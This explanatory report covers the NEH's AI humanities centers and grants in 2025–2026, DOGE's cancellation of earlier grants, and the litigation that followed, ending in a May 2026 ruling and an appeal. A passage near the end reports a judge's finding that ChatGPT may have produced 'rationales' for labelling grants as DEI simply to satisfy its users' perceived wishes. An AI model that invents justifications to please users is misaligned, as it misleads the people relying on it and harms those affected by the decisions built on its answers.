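The National Endowment for the Humanities made its larger AI awards in August 2025, in a round of $34.79 million for 97 projects. About $3.2 million of this went to five new AI centers, according to the agency's *NEH Announces $34.79 Million for 97 Humanities Projects*. Its full list, *Grant Awards and Offers, August 2025* (2025), gives the amounts.

| Institution | Director | Subject | Outright funds | Matching funds |
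|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown University | Mark Fisher | AI and the individual's experience of democratic life | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| University of Notre Dame | Thomas Stapleford | Virtue ethics and generative AI | $500,000 | None |
| University of Cincinnati | Andre Curtis-Trudel | Explainability, ethics and trust in AI | $498,430 | None |
| Baylor College of Medicine, with Rice University | Vasiliki Rahimzadeh | Trustworthy AI in health care | $499,495 | $249,642 |
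| University of Wisconsin-Madison | Grant Nelsestuen | AI and uncertainty | $499,563 | $220,000 |
| Total | | | $2,497,488 | $719,642 |

The 2025 centers received almost the same outright funding as the 2024 centers, which had been promised $2,489,709. Nearly all of the $500,000 increase in total funding came from matching funds, which depend on the centers' fundraising.

The subjects are also similar. Georgetown's work on democratic life is close to what UC Davis had planned, and Notre Dame's center, like NC State's, concerns the ethics of AI agents. Wisconsin's themes include creativity, which was Oklahoma's subject. But health care is more prominent than before, and none of the 2025 centers has a subject like Bard's Indigenous protocols for AI.

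Two of the new centers are somewhat closer to technical AI safety than most of the 2024 group. Notre Dame wants to use virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with good character, to inform the design of generative AI as well as its use. Cincinnati will study explainability, meaning whether people can understand why an AI system produced a result. Its plans are still mainly those of a humanities center. The University of Cincinnati's *UC to launch center focused on ethical AI* lists three research projects, an annual conference, lesson plans for schools and a summer camp on AI ethics for high school students. The university's College of Arts and Sciences has promised about $165,000 of its own money.

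All five new centers had applied under the Biden administration's rules. NEH had published the call for applications in September 2024, with a December deadline, and had encouraged centers interested in "equity, privacy, and civil-rights topics". It had estimated that it would fund five centers in August 2025, for about $2.5 million in outright funds, and it did. NEH had therefore planned to fund new centers before DOGE arrived, and it need not have paid for them with money taken from the old ones.

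However, McDonald was still acting chair, and the chair makes the final choice of grants. He could have passed over applications that put more emphasis on equity. The list of winners alone cannot rule this out, because it does not show who else applied.

Universities that lost grants in April could still get new ones in August. NC State, whose AI center grant DOGE had cancelled, won $172,167 for an edition of Charles Dickens's working notes. Georgetown had lost grants for Coptic linguistics and a summer institute on slavery, but its two technology awards in 2025 were worth up to $900,000.

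The August round also included five smaller grants for projects that involved AI:

- Brown University received $249,956 to analyze how knowledge passed between Jewish communities, using AI on a large collection of texts.
- Georgia Tech received $249,964 to trace relationships between ancient Greek and Roman buildings with machine learning.
- The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, received $199,738 for a journal issue on generative AI and human connection in health care.
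- The University of California, Berkeley received $198,512 for a summer institute on self-knowledge in humans and AI systems.
- The University of San Diego received $50,000 for a conference on how AI could help disabled people.

Together with the five centers and the Wisconsin certificate, these brought the NEH's new AI grants to 11 by the end of August, worth up to $4.3 million. The 19 AI-related grants that DOGE had cancelled had an approved value of about $4.6 million. That total includes amounts for the Kansas course and the Eastern Connecticut curriculum taken from Granted AI's *Humanities Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a commercial site's copy of an NEH page. The agency had therefore replaced most of the money, but for different projects and mostly at different universities.

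AI remained a minor subject for the NEH. In the same round it gave the University of Virginia $10 million, its largest grant ever, for editions of documents from the founding of the United States. That was about three times as much as all five AI centers combined could receive.

### New wording, and a competition that closed early

On July 8, 2025, between the two rounds, NEH opened a third competition for AI centers. As before, it expected to make about five awards of up to $500,000 in outright funds and $250,000 in matching funds, but it had changed its description of what it wanted.

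| | September 2024 call | July 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Required focus | Ethical, legal or societal implications of AI | Social and cultural aspects of AI, and how knowledge of them can advance US leadership in AI |
| Topics of particular interest | Truth, trust and democracy; safety and security; privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | Economic competitiveness, national security, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy and human flourishing |
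| Equity | Encouraged as a topic | Not among the topics of interest |
| Policy basis | Biden White House's 2023 AI research plan | No AI plan cited |
| International work | US scholars must contribute significantly | US scholars must set the agenda |

The change was limited. Civil rights and privacy stayed on the list, and a center on AI and surveillance, for example, could have applied under either version. But the requirement to help advance American leadership is harder to reconcile with some of the earlier work. A scholar who thought the country was developing AI too quickly would have had to explain how making that argument helped advance American leadership.

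The new call also made funding after the first year depend on satisfactory performance, on Congress providing the money, and on a decision that continuing the funding was "in the best interest of the Federal Government". That last condition would have given the NEH an easier way to end a center's funding partway through.

Applications were due on October 1, and Boston University's *Limited Submission Opportunity* (2025) gave its researchers the same date. But on Grants.gov, the federal portal for grant applications, the competition closed on August 27, five weeks early. NEH's entry listed the August 27 date by September 10, 2025, and still listed it after an update in May 2026. NEH gave no reason in the entry.

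The NEH may have lacked the staff or money to judge another round. It had lost most of its employees in June, and it merged its grantmaking offices a week before the competition closed. In May 2025, Trump had proposed eliminating the NEH and 15 other small agencies in the 2026 budget, according to UPI. But the layoffs and the budget proposal cannot be the whole explanation, because the agency already knew about both when it opened the competition. A court order in late July, which barred the NEH from giving some of the cancelled grants' money to others, may also have left it less certain of what it could spend.

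### AI funding in 2026

The agency survived the proposal to eliminate it and announced a $41 million round of grants in July 2026. Veltman (2026) reported for NPR that the round emphasized the country's founding era. The historian Sarah Weicksel thought this emphasis natural for the 250th anniversary, but she was concerned about whether it would continue and saw a focus on the founding generation "at the exclusion of other topics". In *An Update on NEH Funding Priorities*, the agency said it still accepted and funded applications in all areas of the humanities.

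The NEH probably funded no new AI centers in 2026. It had planned to announce the winners of the third competition that April, but it closed the competition before most universities would have applied. Applicants could still seek funding for smaller AI projects through general programs such as fellowships.

In July 2026, the National Endowment for the Humanities still listed the AI initiative on its *Initiatives* page, alongside the 250th anniversary and international engagement. The page described the initiative's subject as the challenges and opportunities of AI for "American civic and social life". By September, the main menu of the agency's website named only the other two initiatives. That is weak evidence that the AI initiative had ended, because a website menu need not list everything an agency does.

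Granted AI's copy of the NEH's AI page still listed the five 2024 centers as examples of what the initiative had funded, without mentioning the cancellations. It did not mention the 2025 centers either, so the agency had probably left old text in place.

### The lawsuits

The American Council of Learned Societies and two other scholarly associations sued the NEH and DOGE on May 1, 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The Authors Guild and several scholars filed a second suit on May 12, a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position. Judge McMahon combined the two cases two days later.

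The plaintiffs won their first important ruling on July 25, 2025. McMahon suspended the cancellations for the proposed class and ordered the NEH not to give the money to anyone else while the case continued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. She did not order the agency to pay the grants because she believed that such an order had to come from the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the US government.

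This may not have helped the AI centers much. The Authors Guild had sued on behalf of individual scholars, but the NEH had awarded the centers' grants to universities.

UC Davis may have gotten its grant back almost a year before the other four centers, through a separate case. In its July order, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) mentioned that a California judge had restored NEH grants to "select researchers at the University of California" on June 23, in *Thakur v. Trump*. The grant to Milburn's center at UC Davis could have been among them, but McMahon did not name the researchers.

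The case then became a dispute over evidence. The government at first produced only 23 documents from the NEH to explain about 1,400 cancellations. In December 2025, McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and had to include DOGE's own files, including the spreadsheet the two agencies had shared. The government handed over about 3,700 documents in January but withheld 96 as privileged. McMahon ordered it to produce those as well. Much of what the public knows about how DOGE chose the grants comes from these rulings.

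### The ruling of May 2026

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs and certified the class. She called the cancellations the largest mass termination of grants in the agency's history. She found that they violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

On free speech, McMahon held that the government had punished grantees for views it associated with DEI and their perceived connections to the Biden administration. The Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* quotes her calling the DEI cancellations "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination". On equal protection, she held that DOGE had classified grants by characteristics such as race, sex and religion without a rational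 connection to any legitimate purpose.

The court also found that Congress had not given DOGE the power to revoke NEH grants. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reported that the law governing the NEH did not authorize the cancellations either.

The finding that DOGE had no power to cancel any grant is probably the most important one for the AI grants, because it applies regardless of why DOGE chose a particular grant. Most of the AI grants had little to do with DEI, so a ruling that concerned only DEI might not help some of them. The AI grants could also rely on the finding about connections to the Biden administration, since Biden's NEH had created the AI initiative and tied it to his executive order.

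McMahon also criticized DOGE's use of ChatGPT. Fox had testified that he and Cavanaugh formed their own views and used ChatGPT's answers only to explain them. According to the Authors Guild, McMahon thought ChatGPT might have inferred from the men's repeated requests that they wanted reasons to label grants as DEI, and "supplied 'rationales' simply in order to satisfy the user's perceived demand". She took the lack of reasoning in many answers as a sign of this.

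Her explanation is plausible because chatbots often tell users what they seem to want to hear. But Fox's question was broad enough to produce many of the same answers anyway.

### Why reinstatement did not mean payment

McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations, ordered it to rescind them and prohibited it from giving the money to others. The order legally restored the grants but did not require the NEH to pay any university a specific amount by a specific date.

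Even if the NEH had cooperated, the centers would not have received their half a million dollars each all at once, because the agency pays for costs as they arise. A university has to restart a project before it can request much money. Thirteen months had passed since the cancellations, and some of the planned work was out of date. Oklahoma, for example, had meant to hold the first of its three conferences in the fall of 2025. A center whose three-year grant began in October 2024 had lost more than a third of its time and would need an extension to carry out its original plan. The NEH also had far fewer people to revise budgets and schedules for more than 1,400 grants.

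The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) reports that the agency began restoring grants after the ruling. By September 2026, a banner on the agency's website linked to information for grantees about reinstatement. It is unclear whether any of the five 2024 centers has received money since the ruling.

Any payments may be smaller than expected because the plaintiffs' lawyers want a share. On May 29 they asked McMahon to order the government to set aside 15 percent of the money paid out, in case she later awarded them fees. They cited a rule that lawyers who recover money for people other than their clients can usually claim a reasonable fee from it.

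On August 5, 2026, McMahon allowed 2.5 percent to be set aside, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. She agreed that once the NEH had paid everything out, the lawyers would have no practical way to collect from the grantees. But she wanted to reserve no more than a realistic fee would require, because grantees could not use that money for the work the NEH had approved, and the lawyers might recover their fees from the government instead. A center with $500,000 still to come would have $12,500 set aside instead of $75,000. McMahon has not decided whether the lawyers will get any of the reserved money, and said she would wait until the government had exhausted its appeals.

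The government had appealed on July 6 to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, and the case was still open in late August. The outcome for the AI grants could depend on which parts of the decision the appeals court upholds. If it rejected McMahon's constitutional findings but agreed that DOGE had no authority, the cancellations would still be unlawful. If it decided that the dispute belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, grantees might have to sue there for their money, which could take years and cost much of what a small grant is worth.

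Until the appeal is over, a university that hires people for a reinstated center risks losing the grant again. It may have to promise to pay them itself if that happens.
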